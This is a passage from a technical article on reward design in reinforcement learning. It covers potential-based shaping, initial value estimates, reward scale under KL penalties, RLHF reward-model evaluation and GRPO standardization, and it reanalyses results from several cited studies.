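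Wiewiora extends the result to other algorithms that update value estimates in a similar way, and suggests that designers who use a table could simply set its initial values to the potential. He leaves open whether the result holds for continuous states. Designers can't easily set a neural network's initial output state by state, and an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the result isn't guaranteed to hold in general for deep reinforcement learning.

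*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict" because the two learners must see the same sequence of samples. This criticism seems too harsh for tabular learners. After the same experience, the two choose each action with the same probability, so they learn equally fast on average even if their individual runs differ.

### A perfect potential can still fail

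In candidate 2, the potential equals the optimal V-value, so each action's immediate reward equals its optimal advantage. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, conclude that this potential is optimal for learning efficiency, because the agent can recognize a mistake from the next reward. If transitions are random, the reward equals the advantage only on average, so the agent may need to try an action several times to recognize a mistake.

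Candidates 2 and 3 differ most for a short-sighted learner. Suppose the rewards stay as they are, but the agent uses a discount factor g below 0.9. Under candidate 2, it still moves forward from both states, even if g is zero and only the next reward counts. Under candidate 3, going to the goal from A is worth −1 + g and staying forever is worth −0.1/(1 − g), so staying is better if g is below about 0.68.

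*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that used this property to train with a discount factor of zero. The earlier study's main test was balancing a pole on a cart, with a value function from simulation as the potential. When the value function was too inaccurate, the discount factor had to be higher.

Zou and colleagues don't account for the learner's initial Q-values in their argument, and these can cancel the benefit of even a perfect potential. Suppose the Q-learner trains on candidate 2, but its estimates all start at −1 instead of 0. If it happens to stay in A first, the update target is −0.09 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.99, which is higher than −1, so the estimate for staying rises. With more stays it approaches −0.9, while the estimate for moving forward remains at −1. A purely greedy agent therefore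 never leaves A, even though every reward it receives there is negative.

Müller and Kudenko found a similar effect in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* when they trained Q-learners on a 25 × 25 grid with the optimal V-values as the potential. Learners whose estimates started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to settle, because they couldn't distinguish a correct action from one they hadn't tried. Müller and Kudenko argue that the best initial value is just below zero, so that a correct action rises above the untried ones as soon as the agent finds it. They report that an initial value of 0.01 solved the problem, but their argument requires a negative number, so the minus sign was probably left out by mistake.

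Zou and colleagues learn a potential from a set of similar tasks to approximate the optimal V-values. When the potential is only a guess, its overall level can affect learning as much as how it ranks states.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same number to the potential of every non-terminal state leaves the ranking of those states unchanged. But by Wiewiora's result, it has the same effect as raising or lowering all the initial Q-values.

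In the corridor, a potential of −5 in both A and B adds 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 to the reward for every stay. If the initial estimates are zero and a greedy agent stays in A first, it never leaves. With a potential of 5, shaping subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each stay, so the agent soon tries something else. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal, an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. With optimistic estimates, the time is polynomial if the transitions are deterministic.

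Optimistic initial estimates aren't always best, however, because they make the agent try actions that a good potential would have steered it away from. Müller and Kudenko therefore look for an initial estimate that makes the agent follow the potential from the start. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. The shaped reward should be above this threshold for steps to a higher potential and below it for steps to a lower one.

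To achieve this, they add b/(γ − 1) to the potential, which adds b to the reward of every step that doesn't end the episode. If an ordinary step in the original task earns r, the right choice is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95, a potential based on the distance to the goal, and initial estimates of −1, 0 or 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agents converged within 250,000 steps with the recommended b but not with the other values.

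When every step gave a reward of −1, the recommended b again did best, but some runs converged very quickly and others not at all. This difference comes from the reward on the final step. With Q₀ = 0, the rule gives b = 1, which lowers the potential by 20 everywhere except in terminal states. Any step that ends an episode therefore earns an extra 20, even if the episode ends at the time limit, because the potential has to be zero there too. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

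The constant also mattered for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential and trained ten agents for each value of b. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which roughly matches the rule, did best. In Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than unshaped ones, while those with a positive b hardly learned. The ranking of states was the same in each case, so these differences come from the constant alone.

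### A controlled comparison of two potentials

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared potentials in a larger experiment. They registered the conditions, measures and main statistical tests before training 160 agents, ten for each combination of task, view and reward. The agents used PPO, a popular algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, using V-values estimated by a second network, the critic.

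The agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around itself. It earns a reward only at the goal, with slightly more for arriving sooner. Episodes last at most 324 steps.

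One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. Both were scaled to equal −1 at the start and set to zero in terminal states. The table shows the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over three million training steps. The number in brackets is how many of the ten agents never learned the task.

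| Task and view | Sparse reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

The shortest-path potential helped a lot in LavaCrossing. Its lead over the sparse reward was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). It also beat the straight-line potential with both views. Agents trained on the sparse reward mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening, and the shortest path leads straight through it. In 88% of their episodes that ran out of time, the agent never crossed the line.

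The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in LavaCrossing, but it slowed learning in SimpleCrossing with the smaller view. That loss of 0.12 was the clearest effect of either potential relative to the sparse reward (p = 0.002). The loss with the shortest-path potential was larger, at 0.29, but was not statistically significant (p = 0.22) because seven agents learned well and three learned nothing.

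For contrast, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained 20 agents with a bonus for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. None of them learned either task. Moving back and forth between two squares can earn up to about 2 in discounted reward, more than the goal itself, so this bonus can change the optimal policy. The two potentials can't change the optimal policy, apart from a small remainder at the time limit, so almost all of their effect is on learning.

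### Why did more agents step into lava?

During the first 500,000 steps in LavaCrossing with the 7 × 7 view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava under the sparse reward, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. The registered tests did not cover deaths, but the increase with shaping fits a prediction that Khabibullaev and Dandekar derived from the shaping formula.

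The potential is negative everywhere except in terminal states, where it must be zero, so stepping from s into lava earns a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, this is about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same discounted total of 1 whether the agent ends in lava or at the goal, so the agent gains nothing by dying. But early in training the critic's estimates are poor, and the immediate bonus can outweigh what the agent loses later.

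The straight-line potential probably caused more deaths than the shortest-path one because it draws the agent towards the lava instead of the opening. Lowering the potential next to the lava didn't help, because this reduces the reward for approaching the lava but increases the bonus for stepping into it by the same amount.

These deaths happened in a simulation, and the shortest-path potential still produced the best agents. But for a physical robot, a reward that doubles the number of early accidents might be unacceptable even if the final policy is the same.

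### Why did some agents go round in circles?

In SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops. Almost all of their training episodes ran to the time limit. Splitting the shaping term into two parts suggests a reason:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = (Φ(s') − Φ(s)) − (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The first part rewards progress. The second depends only on where the agent arrives. With a negative potential, it gives a small bonus for every step, even one spent turning on the spot or bumping into a wall. This is the bonus for staying that a potential of −5 creates in the corridor. If γ = 0.99 and the agent stays as far from the goal as it started, the bonus adds up to about 3.2 over 324 steps, before discounting. In a successful episode of 20 steps, it adds up to about 0.1.

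In the stuck runs, episodes that ran out of time had undiscounted returns of 2.51 to 2.77, while those that reached the goal had returns of 2.11 to 2.14. With discounting, reaching the goal gives the higher return, but PPO learns from rewards over shorter stretches and the critic's estimates, not from the discounted return of whole episodes. The training program here also rescaled the rewards.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential, which turns the bonus for standing still into a small penalty. The shift also reduced the reward for the step into the goal. Two of ten agents still never learned, and loops were about as common as before. They conclude that the per-step bonus can't be the whole explanation. They planned this test after seeing the earlier results, and ten runs are too few to rule out a partial effect.

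The critic is another possible cause. If it started out estimating V − Φ, it would have the same errors under the shaped reward as an ordinary critic has under the original reward. This is the PPO counterpart of Wiewiora's result. But a real critic has to learn V − Φ, and the potential Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map, while the critic's input covers only 25 squares. A smaller view might therefore make shaping harder to use. The registered comparison, which measured how quickly agents reached the goal after crossing the line, showed no clear effect of view size.

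The experiment used one PPO configuration, two small tasks and agents without memory. It also can't separate the effect of shaping from the effect of extra information, because the shortest-path potential uses a map that the agent never sees. Giving the shortest-path distance directly to the critic might have helped as much.

Jeon and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in a more complex task. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, with extra reward terms that favoured an upright body, a suitable height and symmetrical legs. They ran PPO ten times each with the basic rewards alone, with the extra terms added as ordinary bonuses, and with the extra terms added as potentials. Potentials brought "only marginal benefits in convergence speed", but the results were less sensitive to the weights of potentials than to those of ordinary bonuses. Training was also more stable when they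 left γ out of the shaping term. Leaving it out removes the per-step part, but also gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk and colleagues set the potential to η times the agent's current estimate of the optimal V-value, instead of designing it by hand. The designer picks the number η. The potential changes as the agent learns, and they prove that no fixed potential would produce the same updates.

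They added this to DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games for ten million steps, with five seeds for each game and value of η. With the best non-zero η for each game, the score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level.

This comparison is biased in favour of shaping. The shaped agents had six chances in each game, with η between 0.5 and 10, while the unshaped agent had one, so some improvement would be likely even if η had no effect. The convergence proof also covers only values of η up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for the discount factor in these experiments. The smallest value tested was about 100 times larger.

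There is also a simpler explanation for part of the gain. In the most basic method for learning V-values, the error with this potential is

r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − (1 + η)V(s) = (1 + η)(r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s))

The right-hand side is 1 + η times the ordinary error for a reward divided by 1 + η. With η = 2, which did best overall, shaping has the same effect as tripling the learning rate and dividing the rewards by three. The match isn't exact in DQN, where the update has an extra term that depends on the advantages. But unshaped agents with several learning rates would have been a fairer comparison. Unlike a potential based on a map, one taken from the agent's own estimates gives it no new information about the task.

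### Potentials from language and vision models

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose using a large language model's estimate of the agent's progress as the potential, which can supply outside information without a hand-made map. They conclude that a poor potential "can only slow learning", because potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy. They checked in a three-state example that the optimal policy stays the same even with a deliberately misleading potential, but left learning speed to later work. When training time is limited, slower learning can still mean failure, as it did for the three agents that never learned SimpleCrossing.

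*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (June 2026), also by Müller and Kudenko, measures how shaping affects learning. A vision-language model compares pairs of images from training and picks the one closer to a goal described in a sentence. A second network learns a score from these choices, and the potential is this score mapped to the range 0 to 0.9. The experiments covered seven simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a window or a microwave, with five training runs per method.

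The models were small, and their choices were often wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the same position would score 49.5%. Shaping still sped up learning compared with the sparse reward in the five tasks where accuracy was above 49.5%. In the other two, opening a drawer and opening a door, it helped only slightly. Adding the learned score directly to the sparse reward, instead of using it as a potential, worked about as well in two tasks but interfered with learning a good policy in three others.

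To test the effect of accuracy alone, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer a fixed share of the time. They trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on the door task. Agents learned clearly faster than with the sparse reward when accuracy was 60% or higher. When most answers were wrong, they tended to start more slowly. But even agents given only wrong answers eventually overtook those trained on the sparse reward, perhaps because any potential made them explore more. Learning faster than with the sparse reward is therefore weak evidence that a potential is accurate.

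## Should a score ignore the scale of a reward?

EPIC and STARC both divide out a reward's scale. This makes sense for an agent that maximizes only expected return, since rescaling the reward doesn't change its best policy. But many training methods also reward randomness or penalize departures from an earlier policy. Scale then matters because it determines how much the original reward counts relative to that bonus or penalty.

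### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Entropy measures how random a policy's choices are. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of it to the return, usually to keep the agent exploring. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a policy π has moved from a fixed reference policy:

KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))

With a KL penalty, the agent maximizes E[R] − λKL, where λ is the penalty coefficient. If the reference policy is uniform, the KL divergence is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

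Multiplying the rewards by c gives

E[cR] − λKL = c(E[R] − (λ/c)KL)

The c outside the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by c gives the same optimal policy as dividing the coefficient by c.

Suppose the agent chooses between two answers worth 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and p is the probability of the better answer. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

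ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1/λ

With λ = 1, the policy gives the better answer with probability p = 0.73. If we multiply the rewards by 5, or reduce λ to 0.2, p rises to 0.99. EPIC and STARC can't distinguish the original reward from the rescaled one, although at λ = 1 the resulting policies give the worse answer 27% of the time with the original and 1% with the rescaled reward.

A larger scale isn't always better. The KL penalty often protects against errors in the reward, and scaling up the reward weakens that protection. Suppose there is also a third answer, worth 0, to which the reward wrongly gives 2. The reference policy gives this answer 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two. With λ = 1, the optimal policy gives the third answer about 4% of the time, and the average true value is 0.70. If the reward is multiplied by 5, the optimal policy gives that answer 75% of the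 time, and the average true value drops to 0.25.

### Shaping is still safe

Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change the entropy or KL term, which depends only on the policy. The sum of the two therefore falls by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

We can check this in the corridor by adding an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1 for each choice. Under the sparse reward, an agent in B moves to the goal with a probability of only 0.22 per step, because staying lets it collect more bonuses. The probability is the same under candidates 2 and 3, but it is 0.65 when the sparse reward is multiplied by 10.

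A maximal causal entropy policy is one that is optimal with an entropy bonus. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the bonus's coefficient is known, two rewards produce the same such policy if and only if they differ by shaping and redistribution over next states. Rescaling a reward can therefore change this policy, although it preserves the ordering of policies by expected return.

If we know the policy but not the coefficient λ, we can only work out the ratio of the reward to λ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which infers rewards from behaviour, sets λ to 1 and treats the scale as part of the reward. It also notes that the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities is a reward that explains the behaviour. In the two-answer example, ln 0.73 and ln 0.27 differ by 1. That is the right gap if λ was 1, but a gap of 5 with λ = 5 would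 have produced the same behaviour.

### Rewards for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between responses, then use it to train a language model, usually with a KL penalty. The reward model typically gives one number to a whole response, so we can treat the prompt as the state and the response as a single action that ends the episode. The potential Φ must be zero after the response, so shaping can only subtract Φ(prompt), an offset that is the same for all responses to that prompt.

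The standard score for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the model puts in the right order. This score doesn't change when an offset that depends only on the prompt is added to the reward, and it shouldn't. But it also doesn't change under any distortion that preserves the order of responses within a prompt, including multiplying the rewards for each prompt by a different positive number.

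Scaling factors that vary by prompt cause more trouble than a single factor for all rewards, because changing λ can't undo them. Suppose two prompts each have a good answer worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and the reward model multiplies its scores on the second prompt by 0.001, which leaves pairwise accuracy at 100%. With a uniform reference and λ = 1, the optimal policy gives the good answer 73% of the time on the first prompt and 50.02% of the time on the second. A smaller λ would help on the second prompt but would almost remove the penalty on the first.

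The usual way of fitting a reward model gives its scale a meaning. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers the first of two responses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards. If people choose the first response 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1, and if they choose it 99.3% of the time, the gap is 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of noise determine the scale of the reward, while error-free comparisons of complete runs do not. But the scale shows how consistently people choose one response, which may differ from how much better it is. Almost everyone might prefer the version of a letter without a spelling mistake, even though the mistake hardly matters.

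### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the spread of rewards, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the current policy's responses to a prompt. It is low if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

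The two-answer example shows why this slows learning. If the probabilities come from a softmax, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the difference between the two logits (the inputs to the softmax) is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂), and the reward variance is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)². Both are small if the rewards are close together or if the policy almost always gives the same answer.

Their first theorem applies to any policy that generates text token by token with a softmax. The time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

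(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

This holds for both the true reward and the one used in training. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower bound on the time rises by a factor of 10. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

A second theorem covers simplified policies with a separate logit for each response. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it rise much faster. The inaccurate model does this by giving a high score to one good response and low scores to all the others, in nearly any order. A third theorem shows that the initial policy can determine which of two reward models works better.

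These results don't mean that multiplying a reward by 1,000 improves it. Without a penalty, small gradient steps on the multiplied reward follow the same path 1,000 times as fast, just as they would if the learning rate were 1,000 times higher. Razin and colleagues therefore put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. A strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking of responses within each prompt perfect.

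| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Fitted, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Fitted, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Fitted, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Fitted, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
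| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the shrunk reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a fitted reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from fitted models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors. High variance therefore helps mostly by making the true reward rise faster.

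Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's. But in four repeats with a smaller model and other changes, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance predicted the gain in the reward used for training much better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98. This fits the theory, since a policy can quickly learn to score higher under a reward model that is wrong.

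The common scale in these experiments leaves the measured variance sensitive to the counterpart of shaping, which is a weakness. Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its standard deviation over responses to all prompts together, which includes differences between prompts. The true reward's variance of 0.256 implies that roughly three quarters of its total variation was between prompts. Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt can increase the variation between prompts and so lower the measured variance, even though the gaps between responses to the same prompt stay the same.

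One repeat avoided this by dividing each reward by the square root of its average variance within prompts. The variance from the original method still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in the training reward. The division gave all the rewards the same average variance during training, so differences in that average can't have caused the correlation. How the variance was spread over prompts, or some other difference between the reward models, must have mattered too.

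Another experiment used four public reward models, and the best one depended on the language model. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the highest accuracy on the dataset's responses (0.860) and produced the largest true gain for one version of Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.320. For the instruction-tuned version, it produced the smallest gain, 0.097, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest, 0.124. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model, but it was the least accurate and never produced the largest true gain. A fixed benchmark gives a reward model the same accuracy whichever language model it trains, so it can't predict these reversals.

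### Can a better accuracy score solve this?

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) continue this work by studying which reward errors hurt training. They show that an error can slow training even if the best response still ranks first.

Suppose the best response is worth 1 and all others −1, but the reward model gives 0.8 to one common bad response. The policy initially produces the best response with probability 0.001 and this bad one with probability 0.1. In the simplest setting, a response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward), so the bad response's logit initially grows about 90 times as fast as the best response's. The policy may then get stuck on the bad response for a long time, and the delay grows without bound as the initial probability of the best response approaches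 zero.

Conversely, if the common response really is worth 0.8, wrongly giving it −1 can speed up training by keeping the policy from settling on it. Pairwise accuracy still counts this as an error.

Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy. It does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average reward on that prompt, since training is then unlikely to make that response more common. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

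The new score depends on the policy but still doesn't change with the reward's scale, even when the scale differs from prompt to prompt. Multiplying the rewards on a prompt by a positive number multiplies the policy's average too, so no comparison changes. The score differs only in leaving some errors uncounted, so a reward that ranks everything correctly always gets 100%, including the true reward that Razin and colleagues shrank on half of the prompts.

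### Which training steps remove scale?

Whether scale affects training also depends on what the program does to the rewards before it updates the policy. GRPO, a popular algorithm for language models, samples a group of G responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) writes the result as

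A_i = (R_i − mean) / √(variance + ε)

where ε is zero or a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean removes any prompt-only offset. The division removes scale separately for each prompt, unless the rewards are so close together that ε matters. No advantage can exceed √(G − 1), or about 2.6 in a group of eight, however large the rewards are.

Other algorithms, including RLOO and Dr. GRPO (a variant of GRPO without the division), only subtract a baseline and so keep the reward's scale, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

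Some programs instead divide all rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. Once the estimate has adjusted, this removes any factor shared by all the rewards, but differences in scale between prompts or states remain. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam have a similar effect. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size, so multiplying the whole loss by 10 has almost no effect on the updates. But if the loss contains a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, multiplying only the rewards changes the balance between the terms.

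| Step | Prompt-only offset | One factor for all rewards | A different factor for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Also divide by the group's standard deviation | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Divide by one standard deviation for all prompts | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Adam, without a penalty or bonus | Kept | Removed | Kept |

By this reasoning, GRPO should almost completely undo the factor of 0.001 by which Razin and colleagues shrank the true reward, because the shrunken reward still has the correct ranking and relative gaps within each prompt. They repeated some experiments with GRPO, but only those with public reward models, so they didn't test this. GRPO can't correct low variance that comes from the policy. If a good response has a probability of 0.001, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain one, and a group with identical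 rewards gives no training signal.

Standardizing also changes how a KL penalty works. If the program adds the penalty after standardizing, dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation σ has the same effect as changing the penalty coefficient on that prompt from λ to λσ. In the two-answer example with λ = 2, the ordinary optimum gives the better answer a probability of 0.62. With standardized rewards and large groups, training from a uniform policy settles at about 0.76, whether the gap between the answers is 1 or 5. With λ = 1, the ordinary optimum is 0.73, but training on standardized rewards keeps pushing the probability towards 1. If the program subtracts the penalty from the rewards before standardizing, the balance between reward and penalty still depends on the reward's scale.

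### What training loses when it removes scale

With two responses per prompt, standardizing the rewards keeps only the sign of their difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. A gap of 0.001 then has the same effect as a gap of 1. This is useful if the reward model has shrunk a real difference but harmful if the gap is noise.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender trained on the choices of up to 40 people per example. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation can give a list with an item that one person named the same advantage as a list with an item that all 40 named. In one run without a control on list length, training with fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but it kept improving when the standard deviation was taken over the whole batch. With a 2B model, however, dividing by each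 group's standard deviation gave better results, so the problem doesn't always arise.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when a reward model gave dense, noisy scores. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and error-free.

Scale can also carry information that the task needs. Suppose a model forecasts an event whose true probability is 80%, and its reward is minus the squared error of its forecast. For forecasts near 0.8, raising the forecast slightly gains 0.4 per unit when the event happens and loses 1.6 per unit when it doesn't. These balance on average, because 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6, so training keeps the forecast near 0.8. Standardizing rewards within a group of similar forecasts makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the event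 happens four times as often as it doesn't, training then pushes the forecast towards certainty.

*AlphaBet* (2026) reports this kind of overconfidence in experiments with GLM-4.5-Air. Standardizing made the model's probabilities worse under both scoring rules tested. The accuracy of its top choice stayed about the same, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

When a reward has several parts, their relative scale matters even if the program standardizes the total. Suppose three responses have quality rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and the third gets a bonus of 0.06 for being short. The mean rises to 0.52, so the first response has a negative advantage although its reward hasn't changed. If the quality rewards were ten times as large, the first response would still have a positive advantage after the same bonus.

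Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often a method that adjusts rewards for length reverses the sign of an advantage. On the same stored responses, it reversed 11.73% of advantages with finely graded rewards, but only 0.30% when they converted the rewards to two values. They propose computing advantages from quality alone, then adding the length bonus only to responses with a positive advantage.

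### When should a score divide scale out?

A score of specification should divide out a factor that all the rewards share, because the factor doesn't change how the reward ranks behaviour. A score meant to predict the result of training can reasonably do the same if the designer will tune the penalty coefficient separately for each candidate, because the tuning can compensate for any common factor.

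If the coefficient λ is fixed, the score should include the reward's scale together with λ. One simple choice is the reward's standard deviation within each prompt, under the reference policy, divided by λ. This ratio stays the same if we add a prompt-only offset to the reward or multiply both the reward and λ by the same number. In the two-answer example the ratio is 0.5, and it rises to 2.5 when we multiply only the rewards by 5. When the ratio is small, half its square approximates the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference. For the example's original ratio of 0.5, this gives 0.125, and the exact value is 0.111.

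An average over prompts can hide the prompts where the reward has almost no spread. In the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, λ was 0.05, so the shrunk reward's average variance of 0.111 gives a ratio of about 7. But if the two halves of the prompts were otherwise similar, the ratio was about 9 on one half and 0.01 on the other. A score should therefore show how the ratio varies between prompts, or at least how many prompts have almost no spread.

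*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses scale in a similar way. To predict how much a feature of the responses will change after an edit to the reward model, it uses the covariance within each prompt between the feature and the change in reward. Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the prediction, but doubling the edit doubles it. In the two-answer example, starting from equal probabilities with λ = 1, raising the better answer's reward by 0.1 should raise its probability by about 0.025. For three real upgrades of a reward model, the forecast explained 66% of the variation out of sample. It was less reliable over longer training for artificially edited reward models, whose ranking had reversed by step 200.

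If the program standardizes rewards within each group and adds the KL penalty afterwards, a score that predicts the result of training should also ignore the reward's scale on each prompt. It should compare the gaps between responses with the noise in the reward, since the program will enlarge both.

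## Which invariances should a score have for which purpose?

A designer may use a score to check which behavior earns the most reward, as most arguments for invariance assume, or to predict how well a particular agent will do after training on the reward, as most arguments against invariance assume.

### The case for invariance

As Muslimani and colleagues argue, a score shouldn't give functionally equivalent rewards different marks. If it does, the designer can't tell what a low mark means. If candidate 3 scores worse than the sparse reward, the designer may look for a mistake in the behavior candidate 3 specifies, even though there isn't one.

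A score that is invariant to potential-based shaping also helps separate safe shaping from unsafe. Muslimani and colleagues cite a survey that found shaping to be common in rewards for autonomous driving, and warn that careless shaping can introduce unintended biases. If a designer adds a bonus and the invariant score changes, the bonus is not potential-based and needs checking.

Another argument is that a score crediting guidance can rank a wrong but easily learned reward above a right one. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) proposes a score for how much a reward will improve the learner's current policy. Its practical version considers only the next reward. For each action, it multiplies two differences between that action and the learner's average choice. The first is how much better the action is, judged by its advantage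 under the designer's reward and a good target policy. The second is how much more immediate reward the candidate reward function gives it. The score averages these products, giving more weight to states that both the learner and the target policy visit often.

Suppose a learner in the corridor starts in A and tosses a coin at each step, and the target policy always moves forward. If we set the score of the sparse reward to 1, the formula reduces to

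1.22 × (forward from A − stay in A) + (forward from B − stay in B)

where each term is the candidate's reward for that action. This score grows with the scale of the reward, so we first rescale each candidate to make its largest reward or penalty equal to 1 in size. Candidate 2 then scores 2.1, candidate 4 scores 0.76 and candidate 3 scores −0.1. The score is right that candidate 3 is hard to learn from. But a designer who relied on it alone would prefer candidate 4, under which the best policy is never to reach the goal.

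### The case for sensitivity

The argument against invariance is that training has to end, and equivalent rewards can produce very different agents by then. In SimpleCrossing, three of ten agents trained with a potential that left the optimal policy essentially unchanged never learned the task. A designer can't foresee this from an invariant score.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, went further and dropped the requirement that the agent's reward specify the designer's goal. They start with a particular agent, a distribution over environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history in an environment. The optimal reward is the one that leads this agent to the highest expected fitness, and finding it is known as the optimal-reward problem. Because fitness depends on the whole history, mistakes during learning count as much as the final behaviour.

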